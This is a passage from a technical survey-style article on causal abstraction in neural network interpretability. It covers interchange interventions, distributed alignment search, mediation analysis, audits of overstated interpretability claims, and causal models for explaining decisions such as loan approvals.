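and this matches compare-and-pick only if s₁ − s₂ = b₁ − b₂. In other words, the algorithm is right only about patches that change nothing.

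The error is confined to one worked example in the paper and does not affect the definitions. It even counts in their favour, since they are precise enough for a reader to check the example by hand and find the mistake.

### Measuring partial agreement

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers need a way to say how close the match is. Geiger and colleagues define a general score:

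score = S over i ∼ P of Sim( τ(L under i), H under ω(i) )

Sim compares the two results, P says how often each intervention occurs, and S turns the comparisons into one number. In one example, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the simple one adds only multiples of ten. Rounding down first turns 17 + 25 into 10 + 20 = 30, while rounding down the true sum, 42, gives 40. The simple model is wrong by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead scores a simple model by its largest error, which here would be 10. The largest error is the better score for someone who needs a guarantee, and the average is better for someone who needs a model that is usually about right.

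The most common score for neural networks is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = E over i ∼ P of 1[ output of L under i = output of H under ω(i) ]

The bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't, and E takes the average. If base and source are always the same input, the patch does nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

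If both inputs to the network that finds the larger number are whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 100 input pairs and so 10,000 combinations of base and source. Compare-and-pick agrees with the network on 670 of them, an IIA of 6.7%, although its ordinary accuracy is 100%. Sum-and-difference scores 100% on both measures.

Researchers can check a small network exhaustively, whereas with a language model they would have to test a sample. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Three possible shapes give only 81 inputs, so the researchers could test every combination of a base input and two source inputs, 531,441 in all. The algorithm matched the network every time.

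These definitions cover much of what a common vocabulary needs. The partition specifies which components make up each variable, the alignment map gives the correspondence, ω pairs the interventions, and P specifies the cases that the score covers. But a score doesn't show which other explanations would have scored equally well. For example, a third algorithm could store the signed difference x₁ − x₂ and drop the sign only in its last step. It would also give 6.5 for the patch above, and it would agree with the network on every other interchange of Y₁ and Y₂. IIA therefore rules out compare-and-pick but can't determine whether the network computes a distance or a signed difference.

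### Finding features spread over many units

A partition assigns whole units to each variable. As the toy network for food and service showed, this can fail even when the network does contain the right variables, because each unit may carry a mixture of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that outputs "true" when both of its inputs are true, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

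h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The proposed algorithm keeps a copy of each input, V₁ and V₂, and outputs "true" if both copies are true. Suppose V₁ corresponds to h₁ and V₂ to h₂. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source (1, 1). Patching h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". In the algorithm, copying V₁ from the source makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs "true" and appears to be wrong.

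But the earlier failure came from the choice of axes. The hidden units are the two inputs on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back recovers x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives hidden units of 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, so the network now outputs "true", as the algorithm requires.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by trial and correction. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates to reserve for each variable, and starts from some rotation R. For a given base and source, the patched activations are

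h_new = R⁻¹( R·h_base, with the chosen coordinates taken from R·h_source )

The search compares the network's output after this patch with the algorithm's output after the matching patch. It then changes R slightly to reduce the mismatch and repeats this over many inputs, while the network's weights stay fixed. Some of the rotated coordinates are usually left over, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a separate subspace for activity that does not affect the behaviour.

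The original method required a manual search for how many coordinates each variable needed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a mask learned along with the rotation, and applied this version to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, describes the task Alpaca performed as simple numerical reasoning.

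If features can overlap in the same units, it is less obvious what makes them separate parts. Geiger and colleagues propose two rules taken from ordinary interventions. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting one feature twice must have the same effect as the second setting alone. The digits of a number follow these rules. For example, one can set the tens digit and the units digit in either order, even though both belong to a single number. The two tilted coordinates in the rotated network also follow these rules.

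In the 2023 experiments, distributed alignment search reached an IIA of 100% on two tasks. In the first, hierarchical equality, it found coordinates in a trained network for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". These coordinates did not break down into representations of the individual objects, so the network had computed the relations themselves. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another, where the sentences differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The search found a subspace that records whether the first word implies the second, but this subspace did break down into one part for each word's identity. The network was storing both words, from which the relation follows, and had not necessarily worked out the relation at that point. The researchers needed a further experiment to choose between these two accounts, because a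 perfect score was compatible with both.

Rotations also limit what the search can find. Geiger and colleagues don't want the theory to assume that features are straight directions, and they cite recurrent networks with curved "onion" representations that no rotation would separate. More flexible maps could separate them, but a later theorem shows that if any map is allowed, almost any algorithm will fit.

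### An application to language models

In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) used interchange interventions to study how language models look up facts in a short table of people. Each record lists someone's job, city and other details, and the task is to report one field of the first or last record. The researchers hypothesized that the model first finds the record (SELECT) and then reads the requested field from it (LOAD). If so, at some point the model should hold a reference to a record but not yet an answer.

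In their example, the source prompt contains a query for Alice's job, and the answer is "doctor". The base prompt contains different records and a query for Bob's city. The researchers copied the state after SELECT from the source into the base. If that state contained the answer, the model would output "doctor". If it contained both the record and the requested field, the model would output "lawyer", Alice's job in the base table. If it contained only a reference to the record, the model would combine it with the field from the base prompt and output "Lima", Alice's city in the base table.

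The third outcome occurred in every trial with Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and in 83% of trials with Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence because the hypothesis predicted an answer that neither prompt would have produced by itself, so a patch that only copied the source's answer could not have produced it.

Chen and colleagues then found LOAD, ADD and COMPARE operations in separate tasks and chained them together to perform a new task, calibrating a sensor. The chain was right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a reference that used the model's native computation.

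They also ran tests on transformers compiled from known programs, where they could check every conclusion. One test supports the idea that an explanation should describe what a network computes rather than where it computes it. The researchers compared 12 computations in pairs to determine which pairs performed the same operation. Their method was right on all 66 pairs, while judging by whether two computations used the same attention heads was right on 33, no better than chance.

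The other test concerned whether a network uses the state a researcher has found. Two of the compiled transformers behaved identically and contained two copies of the same intermediate value, but later steps read a different copy in each. Patching one of the copies produced the predicted change in all 64 cases in the transformer that used that copy and in none of 64 in the other. As with probes, finding the right content in a state does not show that the network uses that state.

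### Other methods in the same terms

Geiger and colleagues also translate more than a dozen existing methods into causal abstraction. In each translation, the method tests whether some simple causal model is an abstraction of the network. The simple models turn out to be very different:

| Method | Simple model that it tests | What the simple model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Input → output | Everything inside the network |
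| Mediation analysis | Input → mediator → output | What the mediator's values mean |
| Ablation, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing | Input → output ← switch | How the network uses the part behind the switch |
| Sparse autoencoder | The network in new coordinates | Whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild |

LIME explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. Feeding the network a different input counts as an intervention, so LIME's measure of fit is a case of approximate abstraction. But LIME compares only outputs, so its fit would be perfect for both compare-and-pick and sum-and-difference, and it would give the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour.

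Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen part of the network. If the part carries the whole effect, the simple model is a three-variable chain with no direct arrow from input to output. In the small network, changing the input from (3, 5) to (7, 2) raises the output by 2, and patching only Y₁ and Y₂ raises it by 1.5. These units therefore carry three quarters of the change, and the model needs a direct arrow for the rest. This locates most of the effect but does not show whether Y₁ and Y₂ encode a comparison or a distance, because the middle variable of the chain is just the pair of activations.

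Causal abstraction translates ablation into a simple model where the output has two causes, the input and a switch that records whether the researcher has done the ablation. Causal researchers call this structure a collider. The network behaves normally when the switch is off and loses some ability when it is on. Suppose a researcher erases the supposed food feature from the review network and the ratings stop responding to the food. The simple model then has a variable for whether someone has erased the food information, but none for whether the food was good or bad. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. Circuit analysis has the same form, but its switch records whether the researcher has cut every connection outside the circuit, and the claim is that the behaviour survives.

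Causal scrubbing is a more surprising member of this group because it starts from a detailed algorithm. The method replaces activations throughout the network with values from other inputs, chosen so that the algorithm's variables stay the same. If the algorithm is right, the network's behaviour should stay the same too. A simplified version can be applied to the small network. In compare-and-pick, C has the same value for (3, 5) and (1, 9) because the second number is larger in both, so copying Y₁ and Y₂ from (1, 9) into (3, 5) should not change the output. The output becomes (0 + 8 + 8) / 2 = 8 instead of 5, so scrubbing also rejects the algorithm. But scrubbing uses only swaps that are supposed to make no difference. The researcher never sets C to a new value to see whether the output changes as predicted, so Geiger and colleagues model scrubbing with a switch rather than with the algorithm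 itself.

A sparse autoencoder proposes variables but doesn't test an algorithm. If it reconstructed the activations perfectly, it would be an exact change of coordinates, like the rotation above. In practice the reconstruction always contains some error, so the translation is only approximate. The researcher still has to find out which features, if any, correspond to the variables of an algorithm.

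Steering is the hardest method to fit into the framework. A steering vector can push activations into states that no input would produce. It can even act on a part of the network whose value is the same for every input, where an interchange intervention would have no effect. Geiger and colleagues can still express steering by defining ω for these interventions, but they accept that such an analysis may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

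Zhang objects that the theory mainly formalises existing methods, and that it is about equivalence between models more than about abstraction. The first objection is largely true of these translations, which produce no new findings about any network, but they do make results easier to compare. Two papers may both report that they "causally verified" a food feature, one by ablation and the other with an IIA of 95%. Both results can be expressed in the common notation, which makes it clear that only the second tested what the feature's values do, so the two are not equally strong.

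The language also leaves out probability, which is a gap on the causal side. Geiger and colleagues omit it because the networks they study are deterministic, so their joint model of the dinner and the network simplifies the probabilistic one that Abraham and colleagues used. The average effect of good food on BERT's ratings, for example, is taken over diners who write differently about the same meal, and a deterministic model does not include how common each kind of diner is.

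## The view that every claim should follow the rules of causal inference

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well one proposed algorithm fits a network, but not how many others fit equally well. In a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a network's internals should state the estimand (the quantity being estimated), the class of interventions, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of alternatives that the evidence doesn't rule out. This doesn't require a complete algorithm, so the rule applies to a single probe as much as to a full causal abstraction.

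A researcher who followed the proposal might rewrite the claim "we found the good-food feature in layer six" as "Replacing the value along this direction with its value from the bad-food version of the same review lowers the rating by an average of 0.8 stars over 500 pairs. A direction for praise in general could have produced the same result." Readers can tell what would refute the second version.

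An average also depends on which tests go into it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) therefore treats the population of interventions as part of any patching result. Only the reviews vary if the researcher chose the components in advance, but if the researcher sampled many candidate components, the sampling method also affects the average.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways evidence can fall short of a claim, and a claim can have both problems. In a rung mismatch, the evidence comes from a lower rung of the causal ladder than the claim, as when someone uses a correlation to support a statement about causes. In an identification gap, the evidence is of the right kind, but several answers still fit it.

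### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues work through the ladder for a model that refuses harmful requests. The same distinctions apply to the restaurant reviews:

| Experiment | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts from layer six whether the diner liked the food | "Someone can decode praise of the food from layer six" | "The network represents the food there", or "layer six works out whether the food was good" |
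| Patching layer six with values from bad-food reviews lowers the average rating | "This intervention changes ratings on the reviews tested" | "This is the food mechanism", or "the same will happen with sarcastic reviews" |
| A counterfactual for the lobster review gives two stars instead of four | "For this review, this change in layer six would have cost two stars" | The same statement about any other review |

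A more accurate probe wouldn't support the stronger claims in the first row, because layer six might hold a copy of the information that no later layer uses.

### Three gaps between evidence and claim

The paper's three case studies each compare the quantity that a method identifies with the quantity that the researcher's wording asks for. In the first, a researcher patches a set of components S, sees the behaviour change and calls S "the mechanism". The experiment establishes that

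E over x of p(y | do(h_S = h̃_S), x) ≠ E over x of p(y | x)

where h_S is the normal state of the components and h̃_S the replacement. In words, the patch changes the outputs on average. The wording suggests that S is necessary, which for a particular input x₀ would mean that

output on x₀ with h_S set to 0 ≠ normal output on x₀

Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions. To see why, suppose the review network has two routes, A and B, that carry information about whether the food was good, and that good food adds one star.

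| Experiment | If either route is enough | If the network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A's good-food value into the bad-food run | The star appears | No change |
| Copy A's bad-food value into the good-food run | No change | The star disappears |

Either experiment alone would miss route A in one of the two networks. Running both shows what A contributes, but not whether a route like B exists.

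In the second case study, a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder until both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁ are low, then reports that the features z are concepts. That would require z = PDc, where c lists the strengths of the true concepts, D rescales them and P changes their order. A low loss doesn't guarantee this, and sometimes the wrong features have the lower loss. Suppose that food and service have perpendicular directions, and that in every training review either both were good (1 and 1) or neither was (0 and 0). When both were good, an autoencoder with a separate feature for each has a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One with a single feature halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations perfectly with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training would therefore favor the merged feature, even if the network processes food and service separately.

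The third case study is about steering. Adding a multiple α of a vector v to the activations changes the output distribution,

p(y | do(h = h + αv)) varies with α

and the researcher concludes that the model represents honesty, or has a refusal variable. The toy network from earlier, with a₁ = f + s and a₂ = f − s, shows what can go wrong. Let the rating be 3 + f + s/2, and steer by adding 1 to a₁. This raises both food and service by a half, so the rating rises by 0.75. The vector reliably controls the rating, but it stands for neither food nor service. To change the food alone, the researcher would have to add 1 to both units. Joshi and colleagues therefore call a steering vector a control handle. Before anyone calls it a variable that the network uses, they would want to see that it works on other kinds of text, that it leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and ideally that it passes a test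 of causal abstraction.

### Mediation as a way to organise the field

If every claim needs an estimand, it would help if different methods estimated the same one. Mueller and colleagues propose to organise the field around causal mediation analysis. They call anything that lies between a network's input and its output a mediator, whether it is a single unit, an attention head or a direction. The approach uses three quantities:

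- The total effect is the change in output when the input changes.
- The direct effect is the part that does not pass through the mediator.
- The indirect effect is the change in output when the mediator changes and the input doesn't.

Suppose a researcher runs the good-food and bad-food versions of a review, with a supposed food feature either on or off.

| Text | Food feature | Stars |
|---|---|---|
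| Bad food | Off (normal) | 2 |
| Good food | On (normal) | 4 |
| Good food | Off (patched) | 2.5 |
| Bad food | On (patched) | 3 |

The total effect is 4 − 2 = 2 stars. Changing the text while the feature stays off gives a direct effect of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Turning the feature off in the good review gives an indirect effect of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is three quarters of the total. Turning it on in the bad review raises the rating by 3 − 2 = 1, which is half. The two figures differ because the feature has a larger effect when the rest of the text also praises the food. Both are correct, but a paper that reports "the feature mediates 75% of the effect" has to state which review it started from.

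The total effect depends only on inputs and outputs, so measuring it doesn't show that any particular component is involved. Most of the research that Mueller and colleagues survey therefore reports indirect effects. They classify this research by the type of mediator and by how researchers search for mediators.

| Mediator | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | It carries many features, so the result explains little |
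| Single unit | Researchers can test every one | It often responds to several unrelated things |
| Set of units | It can capture a concept that units share | n units form 2ⁿ sets |
| Attention head | It handles relations between words | It usually has several roles, and other heads may compensate when it is removed |
| Direction or subspace | It can match a concept spread over many units | There are infinitely many, so researchers need an optimiser, which can introduce errors of its own |
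| Nonlinear feature | It can capture shapes such as a circle for the days of the week | Researchers have few methods for finding one |

The amount of computation also matters, because testing N units one by one takes about N runs of the network. Gradient-based approximations need only a fixed number of runs, but they estimate the effect of a patch without performing it, so Mueller and colleagues don't count them as causal. They recommend searching for new kinds of mediator that people can understand and computers can find with little computation, along with standard evaluations for comparing them.

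The survey's change of title shows how far the causal and mechanistic vocabularies have merged. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues presented it as a grounding of "causal interpretability". The version they published in a journal in June 2026 is subtitled as a survey of mechanistic interpretability "through the lens of causal mediation analysis".

Mediation analysis lets researchers measure the effects of different components in the same unit. They can compare a head that accounts for 0.3 stars with a direction that accounts for 1.5, provided they use the same reviews and the same kind of replacement. Mediation analysis is less helpful for choosing the mediators. In the toy network above, a₁ has an indirect effect on the rating, but researchers can't tell from the size of that effect that a₁ mixes food and service.

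### When researchers can recover hidden variables

Causal representation learning studies this problem. It assumes that hidden variables c, such as the quality of the food and the service, produced the data x through an unknown function, x = g(c). Researchers ask under what conditions they could recover c from x. Without further information they can't, because many sets of variables would produce the same data. Joshi and colleagues list three kinds of information that can narrow the choice: interventions on the hidden variables, natural variation between situations, and assumptions about the variables' form, such as independence or sparsity.

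Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply this to language models. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns from the activations for one text at a time. Theirs learns from the difference between the activations for two texts. If activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac, then the difference is

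δz = A δc

and every concept that the two texts share cancels out. The autoencoder rebuilds δz from as few concept changes as it can. Nobody has to label the concepts or know which of them changed.

Their theorem comes in two stages. Without the preference for sparsity, the autoencoder recovers the concepts only up to an invertible mixture, and each steering vector taken from it could change every concept at once. With the preference, it recovers them up to order and scale. The researcher doesn't know in advance which feature is food, or whether 1 means slightly good or superb, but each feature stands for a single concept. The theorem assumes that:

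1. The activations encode concepts linearly.
2. The concepts that vary between paired texts have linearly independent directions, so there are no more of them than there are dimensions.
3. The changes in the data, taken together, cover every direction of concept space.
4. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes to every other concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

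The last assumption matters most. Suppose the true concepts are food and service, and a rival description uses "overall quality", (f + s)/2, and "contrast", (f − s)/2. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so they differ only in how many concepts each needs.

| Change in food and service | Concepts changed | Same change in quality and contrast | Concepts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
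| 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 |

Pairs in which only the food changes favour the true description. Pairs in which food and service change by different amounts favour neither description, and pairs in which they change equally favour the wrong one. The continuity condition prevents equal changes from being common enough to matter. But if food and service always change together, there are no pairs in which only the food changes, and nothing in the data leads the autoencoder to separate the two. More data of the same sort wouldn't help.

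These conditions allow food and service to be strongly correlated, as long as each sometimes changes without the other. For the four aspects of a restaurant review, pairs that each change three aspects would be enough, provided every aspect is sometimes the one left unchanged.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, scoring how well the learned features matched known concepts, where 1 is a perfect match up to order and scale. On pairs of English and French words, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. Its largest advantage was on a set of word pairs that the paper describes as correlated, where it scored 0.90 and the others scored between 0.50 and 0.58. But each pair in that set contrasts English with either French or German, never both, so the set doesn't test the case in which two concepts always change together. Many of the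 test concepts are also either-or contrasts, such as masculine and feminine, and the paper's appendix gives a finite set of possible changes as an example that breaks the continuity condition. Good scores on such data suggest that the method works even where its guarantee doesn't apply, but they are weak evidence for the guarantee itself.

The advantage was smaller on more realistic data. For prompts about refusal, the new method scored 0.62 and the best ordinary autoencoder 0.61, while a probe trained on labelled examples scored 0.90. Recovery was also less closely related to control than the theory suggests. When the researchers gave the autoencoder more features than there were concepts, its match with the known concepts fell from 0.93–0.99 to 0.69–0.76 on five datasets, yet steering became more accurate. Joshi and colleagues now suggest that different tasks need different amounts of recovery.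 Steering may need only the right group of dimensions for a concept, while editing a single fact may need the individual dimensions.

The theorem is about which concepts the activations contain. Even if a concept is recovered perfectly, showing that the network computes with it still requires an intervention, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two audits of how researchers word their claims

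Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals, published between 2021 and 2026, to find out how often claims go further than their evidence. They rated each claim's method and wording separately on the causal ladder. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. After they excluded one purely conceptual claim, the wording was on a higher rung than the method for 99 of 185 claims (53.5%, 95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. Claims in abstracts were not overstated more often than claims elsewhere, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the result.

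Claude Opus 4.5 annotated the claims with human oversight to produce the main scores, and seven language models then scored the same claims again from a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, and was 42% when Opus rescored them. Agreement on the wording, measured by Krippendorff's α (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the wording of only about a third of the claims. In a human-led check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

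The audit's results also depend on its codebook. Hedges such as "may encode" didn't lower a claim's score, and when the researchers stopped counting 12 gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. More seriously, the codebook conflicts with the checklist that the paper offers other researchers. The checklist places "X encodes Y" on the bottom rung, so a researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" has made no mistake, but the audit would record a gap of two rungs. Another appendix treats going from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a failure to exclude alternatives, not a mismatch of rungs, but the codebook scores it as a mismatch. The audit is good evidence that much of the field's language is ambiguous but, as the researchers stress, it isn't evidence that the findings are wrong.

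Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state the assumptions needed for identification. They distinguish validation, which shows what changed when a researcher intervened, from identification, which explains why that change singles out one mechanism. In a patching study, for example, researchers typically assume that the chosen components include every causal path, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest.

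They report two main audits. In the smaller one, a single coder examined ten prominent papers, partly by searching their main text. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not mention them. Five presented a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so with caveats. The other two separated the score from the claim, and both were about how such scores can mislead.

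The larger audit covered 30 papers and used two coders, who read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They again found no sections dedicated to assumptions, and found between 19 and 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's κ of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because an abstract doesn't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, the zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the zero out of ten. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and present them as support for a proposal, not as an estimate of how common the problem is.

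The proposal is sensible despite the thin evidence. Lin and Liu ask researchers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what supports it, to number their assumptions, to test at least one, and to explain what would change if an assumption failed. The proposal doesn't require any particular theory of causation. Lin and Liu concede that the new sections could turn into boilerplate, which they hope reviewers will catch.

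### Can a rerun settle a counterfactual?

The position is strictest about counterfactual claims, which are at the top of the ladder. Joshi and colleagues hold that such claims about language models are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Similar caution is plainly right in medicine, since nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But a researcher can run the same review through the same network twice, changing one activation the second time.

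Joshi and colleagues base their view on the three steps of a counterfactual calculation: infer the background factors, intervene, and recompute. In their example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher wants to know what it would have output if layer five had held the value it takes for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching in that value performs only the intervention, because the researcher lacks a structural model for the other two steps. The first step would be to work out what in the language model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, had led to "Paris".

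In a deterministic network, there is nothing else to work out, because the researcher has both the prompt x₀ and the parameters θ. The calculation becomes:

1. Background factors: x₀ and θ, both known.
2. Intervention: a⁽⁵⁾ = a′, the value from the Colosseum prompt.
3. Result: y′ = N(x₀, θ; do(a⁽⁵⁾ = a′)).

The patched run computes the third line and also fits the paper's own formal definition of a counterfactual output, which is what the model would have produced under the intervention with all other external factors fixed. Aaron Mueller, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier described neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) as "complete" causal graphs that fully explain how an input becomes an output. He uses "counterfactual" there for any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, so an ordinary patch qualifies.

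Researchers benefit from being able to rerun the network. Suppose a patch raises the rating by one star on half the reviews and lowers it by one star on the rest, so the average effect is zero. In a drug trial, researchers could not measure the individual effects that make up that average, but here they can measure the effect on each review.

Some reasons for caution remain. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide, and they note that a transformer's components write to a shared stream that later components read. "What if this attention head had been silent?" could mean that the later heads respond as usual, or that they stay as they were. The answers may differ, so the researcher has to say which question they mean, but they can run both experiments. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so a rerun has to reuse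 the same random draws, which is impossible if nobody saved them. A patch may also create a state that no real input would produce, and the rerun would then correctly answer a question of little interest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such states among the main risks of the method.

The paper's caution is most justified when the variable is a concept, because the answer then depends on the alignment map, or when the question is what the diner would have written. Counterfactuals about the activations themselves are about as easy to test as interventions on them.

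This also affects the audit, whose codebook places activation patching on the middle rung. Most of the 76 one-rung gaps arose where researchers described interventional results in counterfactual language. If a rerun on a stored prompt counts as counterfactual evidence, claims about what would have happened on that prompt no longer have a gap. Claims to have found "the circuit" would still go too far, because a rerun tests only the circuit the researcher found, not others they haven't looked for.

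## The view that explanations need a causal model of the world

Rerunning a network with one activation changed shows what the network would have done, but not what a diner would have written about a different dinner or how a pay rise would affect a loan applicant's savings. Those questions require causal knowledge of the world, and Karimi argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that the field has neglected it. Karimi also rejects the common claim that researchers disagree because there is no correct explanation to compare with. In Karimi's view, the correct explanation is whatever the true causal model implies, however hard that model may be to find.

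### Six questions

Karimi sorts explanation methods by whether they explain the data, the model or a decision, and asks two questions about each. The last column of the table applies these questions to a lender.

| Question | Rung of the causal ladder | Version for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | Association | Why do high earners tend to have larger bank balances? |
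| What underlying factors generate the data? | Association | What determines how much an applicant has saved? |
| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | Intervention | How does the score respond to a higher salary figure? |
| How do the model's internal mechanisms work? | Intervention | Which intermediate values carry the salary to the score? |
| Why this decision for this input? | Counterfactual | Why did the lender refuse this applicant? |
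| Why would the decision differ for another input? | Counterfactual | Would the applicant have got the loan with a higher salary? |

An answer is "accurate and complete" if it matches exactly what the true structural causal model implies. Karimi states in a sufficiency theorem that anyone who has the true model can answer all six questions, and in a necessity theorem that any model with a different equation or a different distribution of background factors gives a wrong answer to at least one of them.

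### Why advice needs a model of the world

The case for this view is strongest when explanations are used as advice. The lender from earlier approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank scores $200,000. A counterfactual explanation might be that the lender would have approved someone with the same balance and a salary of $100,000. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, points out that such statements are always true of the model, because they come from its predictions.

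They become unreliable when somebody turns them into advice: "raise your income and you get the loan". An applicant can raise their salary, but usually can't keep everything else the same. In the example that Karimi and colleagues gave in 2020, people save part of any rise, so the applicant needs less than the explanation suggests. It can also go the other way. Suppose the better-paid job is in another city, and moving there costs the applicant $6,000 in savings. The new score is

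100,000 + 5 × 19,000 = 195,000

The applicant has done what the explanation suggested and is now further from the loan. They could not have foreseen this from the lender's formula, because it doesn't include moving costs. Karimi and colleagues describe a similar problem for a farming team that wants its model to predict a higher rice yield. A counterfactual explanation might suggest planting at a higher altitude. But a field 100 metres higher is about 1°C cooler, and the lower temperature could cancel the benefit.

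They proved that changing only the variables named in the explanation brings about the situation it describes, in general, only if those variables have no effects on the other inputs. Their alternative is to search for the cheapest action rather than the smallest change in the inputs:

minimise cost(A), subject to h(x after A) = approve

Here h is the lender's rule, and "x after A" includes the consequences of action A. If people save 30% of their salary, a rise to $85,000 is enough, as calculated earlier.

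This answer depends on the savings equation being right. If people actually save 20% of their salary, the applicant has 25,000 − 0.2 × 75,000 = 10,000 from other sources. A salary of $85,000 then gives a balance of $27,000 and a score of $220,000, which is $5,000 too low. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) points out that the true causal model is rarely available and that a wrong one can produce advice that doesn't work. One of its remedies is to estimate how the action affects similar people instead of computing the exact counterfactual for this applicant.

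### What the theorems prove

So some questions do need a causal model of the world. The necessity theorem is a much stronger claim, and it rests on an assumption that nearly implies the conclusion by itself. Karimi assumes that the six questions are a "separating family", meaning that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of them. It follows in one step that any model that differs from the true one answers at least one question wrongly.

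Without the assumption, the theorem is false. Suppose that U is either +$1,000 or −$1,000, with equal probability, and compare two models of savings:

Balance = 0.3 × Salary + U

Balance = 0.3 × Salary − U

The two models have different equations but give the same distributions, intervention effects and counterfactuals for salary and balance. For someone with a salary of $50,000 and a balance of $16,000, U is +$1,000 in one model and −$1,000 in the other. Both models predict that this person's balance would have been $19,000 if their salary had been $60,000.

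The models differ in U, so one could argue that they give different answers to one of the six questions, "What underlying factors generate the data?" But if a correct answer has to include the right equations and background factors, that question is simply a request for the causal model, so it's no surprise that answering it requires the causal model. Karimi defends the assumption by noting that two models with the same observational distribution but a reversed arrow will predict different results for some intervention. That is true, but it doesn't apply to the two savings models, which have the same arrows.

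Even when the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that a wrong model fails on at least one question. The model could still be right about the other five, including the one the user cares about.

Another problem is that the theorems refer to a single true model of the process that generated the data, which Karimi distinguishes from the predictive model being explained. But the guide to the six questions assigns questions about bias in the environment to the world's causal model and questions about internal architecture to the network's. If "the true model" covers only the world, it isn't sufficient, because someone could know everything about how people earn and save without knowing that the lender multiplies the balance by five. A model that covered both the world and the predictive model would be sufficient, but most of it would be unnecessary for a question about the lender's formula.

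Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already shown that answering such questions takes little knowledge of the world. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A researcher can change the salary entered for a person without changing what that person earns. To calculate the average effect of such a change on the output, the researcher needs the usual distribution of the other inputs, but the only causal knowledge required is that the inputs cause the output.

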